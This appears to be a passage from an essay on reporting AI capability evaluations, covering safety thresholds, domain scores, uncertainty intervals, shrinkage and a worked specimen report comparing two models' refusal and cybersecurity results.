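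In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the system card for the later Mythos 5.2. He agreed that the model fell short of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold but asked what score would have crossed it. He disputed the decision on AI research, where Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. METR's figure was for a different internal model, so it doesn't prove him right, but an estimate that close to the threshold shows why evaluators should define thresholds precisely before they test.

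OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also assesses models by domain. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented ones. Models at the High level require safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also require them during development. A poor score in biology can't offset a High rating in cybersecurity, as it could in an average.

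The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer successfully argues otherwise, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The developer must evaluate the model and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

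Training compute is a sensible trigger for examining a model because regulators can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and Kearns found that scale is a dominant predictor of performance. But two models trained with the same compute can have very different profiles, so regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine but can't rely on it to predict what they will find.

### What a sound report includes

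An average can hide large differences in accuracy between groups. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised the average without improving the system.

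A report should begin with its purpose, the benchmarks in the overall score and their weights. Burnell and colleagues point out that a plain average over the more than 200 tasks in BIG-bench gives a task about sports as much influence as one about cause and effect. The choice of benchmarks can also change the conclusion. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview was well above trend on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, but that outsiders estimated it was on trend on the public version.

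Every score needs an uncertainty interval. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

The report should also explain what the interval covers. CAISI, for example, prints standard errors in its tables for GLM-5.2 but 95% intervals, which extend about twice as far on each side, in its charts of capability over time. Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread of such refits is only half the true sampling error, because each refit shares most of its benchmarks with the full set. Unless Anthropic corrects for this, its intervals may be much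 too narrow. Even as published, the intervals for Mythos 5.1 (158.2 to 169.0) and Mythos 5 (156.3 to 165.5) overlap heavily.

Besides the overall score, readers need domain scores and the number of benchmarks behind every score, including the overall one. R&D World notes that Anthropic used a subset of only 11 benchmarks for Opus 4.8's score, whereas Mythos 5's score was based on 97.

Evaluators should also mark missing results, because leaving out the test a model does worst on raises its average. CAISI's table for GLM-5.2 clearly marks them, so readers can see that DeepSeek V4 Pro has no complete cyber result.

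The overall score is most misleading on the benchmarks where a model's result is furthest from what that score predicts. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected result for a model with a given ECI. An evaluator could use these curves to list the three or four benchmarks with the largest gaps, which would take only a few lines.

Task-level data let other people check for patterns the evaluator didn't think of. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that outperformed six radiologists overall at screening for breast cancer but missed some cancers that all six found. They also cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

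Task-level results can also make comparisons between models more precise. Suppose two models score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions. If the scores are treated as independent, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. But if task-level results show that only six questions were answered correctly by one model and not the other, and the second model got five of those right, the margin falls to about 5 points, because the other 94 questions no longer add noise.

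Publishing everything would be unwise, however. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to withhold dangerous questions, ways to get around safeguards, and enough of the test set to stop developers from training on it. Evaluators can still describe how they built the test and share full results with trusted bodies.

Test settings can change scores by more than the gaps between models. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. All five models in the table were within 5 points of one another on each of those tests, so changing the prompt could have changed their ranking.

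Finally, safeguards need their own section, because some models differ only in their safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that this is true of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests also need separate figures. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but refused malicious requests least often. Someone who saw only the first result would think the safeguards had improved.

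### Noise, selective emphasis and false alarms

Domain scores are noisier than the total, and some won't be worth reporting by Haberman's criterion, so a long list of them warrants caution. Epoch AI's minimum of two benchmarks per domain is a low bar, but it prevents a single odd benchmark from being treated as a measure of a whole domain.

More scores also give a developer more results to choose from when advertising a model. Suppose a model is equally good in ten domains, and each domain score has a standard error of 4 points. Its highest score will exceed its true level by about 6 points on average, just by chance. A developer who advertised only that score would exaggerate the model's ability, even if they reported the score accurately.

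Withholding domain scores wouldn't solve this, because developers can also manipulate overall scores. Kearns cites research showing that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by a single number. A better remedy is for evaluators to choose the domains before testing and report all the scores. They will still have to replace benchmarks over time, as *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) recommends. Epoch AI could see the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in exploiting flaws only after harder benchmarks came out. Evaluators can update the suite without inviting manipulation by making changes between numbered versions rather than after seeing one model's results.

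Reporting a 90% interval for each domain score can produce false alarms. Each interval has a one in ten chance of missing the true value. If a model's true score in each of ten domains is exactly what its overall score predicts, then on average one of the ten intervals will exclude the predicted score and suggest a strength or weakness that doesn't exist. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

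Wider intervals reduce false alarms but miss more real differences. The last column of this table gives the chance of detecting a real strength of 2.5 standard errors in one domain:

| Interval | Average false alarms in ten domains | Chance of at least one | Chance of detecting the real strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 65% | 80% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 40% | 71% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% | 47% |

A false alarm wastes a little time whether the domain is poetry or hacking, but missing a real jump in hacking ability could be disastrous. An evaluator can name the few dangerous domains in advance, use the 90% interval for those, and use wider intervals for the rest.

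An alarm is also a reason to repeat the test on new tasks. A false alarm has only a 5% chance of recurring in the same direction, which leaves an average of 0.05 false alarms across ten domains. The real strength in the table would raise an alarm in both tests about 65% of the time. Retesting therefore produces fewer false alarms and detects the real strength more often than a single test with a 99% interval, although it requires more tasks.

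Evaluators can also reduce noise by shrinkage, which moves each domain score part of the way towards the value predicted from the overall score:

shrunk score = expected + *k* × (observed − expected)

*k* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the domain score, and *τ* is the standard deviation of the models' true departures from their expected scores in that domain. If both are 6 points, *k* is 0.5, and a model with an expected score of 50 and an observed score of 62 gets a shrunk score of 56. With four times as many tasks, *s* falls to 3 and *k* rises to 0.8, so the shrunk score rises to about 60 and depends less on the overall score.

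Shrinkage works well for ordinary models but can hide an unusual one. Evaluators estimate *τ* from models they have already tested, and a model trained specifically for hacking may be nothing like them. If such a model has an expected score of 40 and an observed score of 80, then *k* = 0.5 reduces its score to 60, and a rule that restricts models above 70 would not restrict it. Evaluators should also report the observed score and use it for any safety threshold.

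### A specimen report for models A and B

A useful report can still fit on one page. The one below covers models A and B, which tied at 65 overall. It is meant to help a company choose a model for office work and apply a rule that restricts any model scoring above 50 in cybersecurity. Apart from the scores introduced earlier, the figures are newly invented. The margins are for 95% intervals.

| Domain | Benchmarks (tasks) | Expected at an overall score of 65 | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
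|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 (200) | 78 | 90 ± 4 | 70 ± 6 | −20 ± 8 |
| Science | 3 (200) | 72 | 80 ± 6 | 65 ± 7 | −15 ± 9 |
| Coding | 3 (150) | 63 | 60 ± 8 | 65 ± 8 | +5 ± 11 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 (100) | 47 | 30 ± 9 | 60 ± 10 | +30 ± 13 |
| Overall | 12 (650) | 65 | 65 ± 3 | 65 ± 4 | 0 ± 5 |

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 25% per domain, fixed before testing | Same |
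| Largest residual | Cybersecurity, −17 | Cybersecurity, +13 |
| Scores on the two cyber benchmarks | 34 and 26 | 68 and 52 |
| Shrunk cyber score (*τ* = 12) | 32 | 58 |
| Missing results | No test of finding unknown flaws | Same |
| Malicious hacking requests refused | 71 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Harmless security requests refused | 2 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Settings | Filters off for capability tests, on for refusals | Same |
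| Task-level results | Public, except for cybersecurity | Same |

Three of the four domain gaps are larger than their margins of error. Allowing for four comparisons would widen the margins by about a quarter, but the same three gaps would still exceed them. The coding gap could easily be due to chance, so the company has no reason to prefer B for programming. If the office work involves a lot of calculation, A is the better choice.

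The cybersecurity rule applies to B but not to A, whether the evaluator uses observed or shrunk scores. B's result is less certain than it looks because the 10-point margin accounts only for the choice of tasks within the two benchmarks, and B barely passed 50 on one of them. A third benchmark would be worth adding, especially one that tests for unknown flaws.

B also refuses more malicious requests than A, though it refuses more harmless ones too. Refusing malicious requests lowers the risk from B's greater hacking ability, but B's 92 out of 100 would give little protection against a determined attacker if its developer published the weights.
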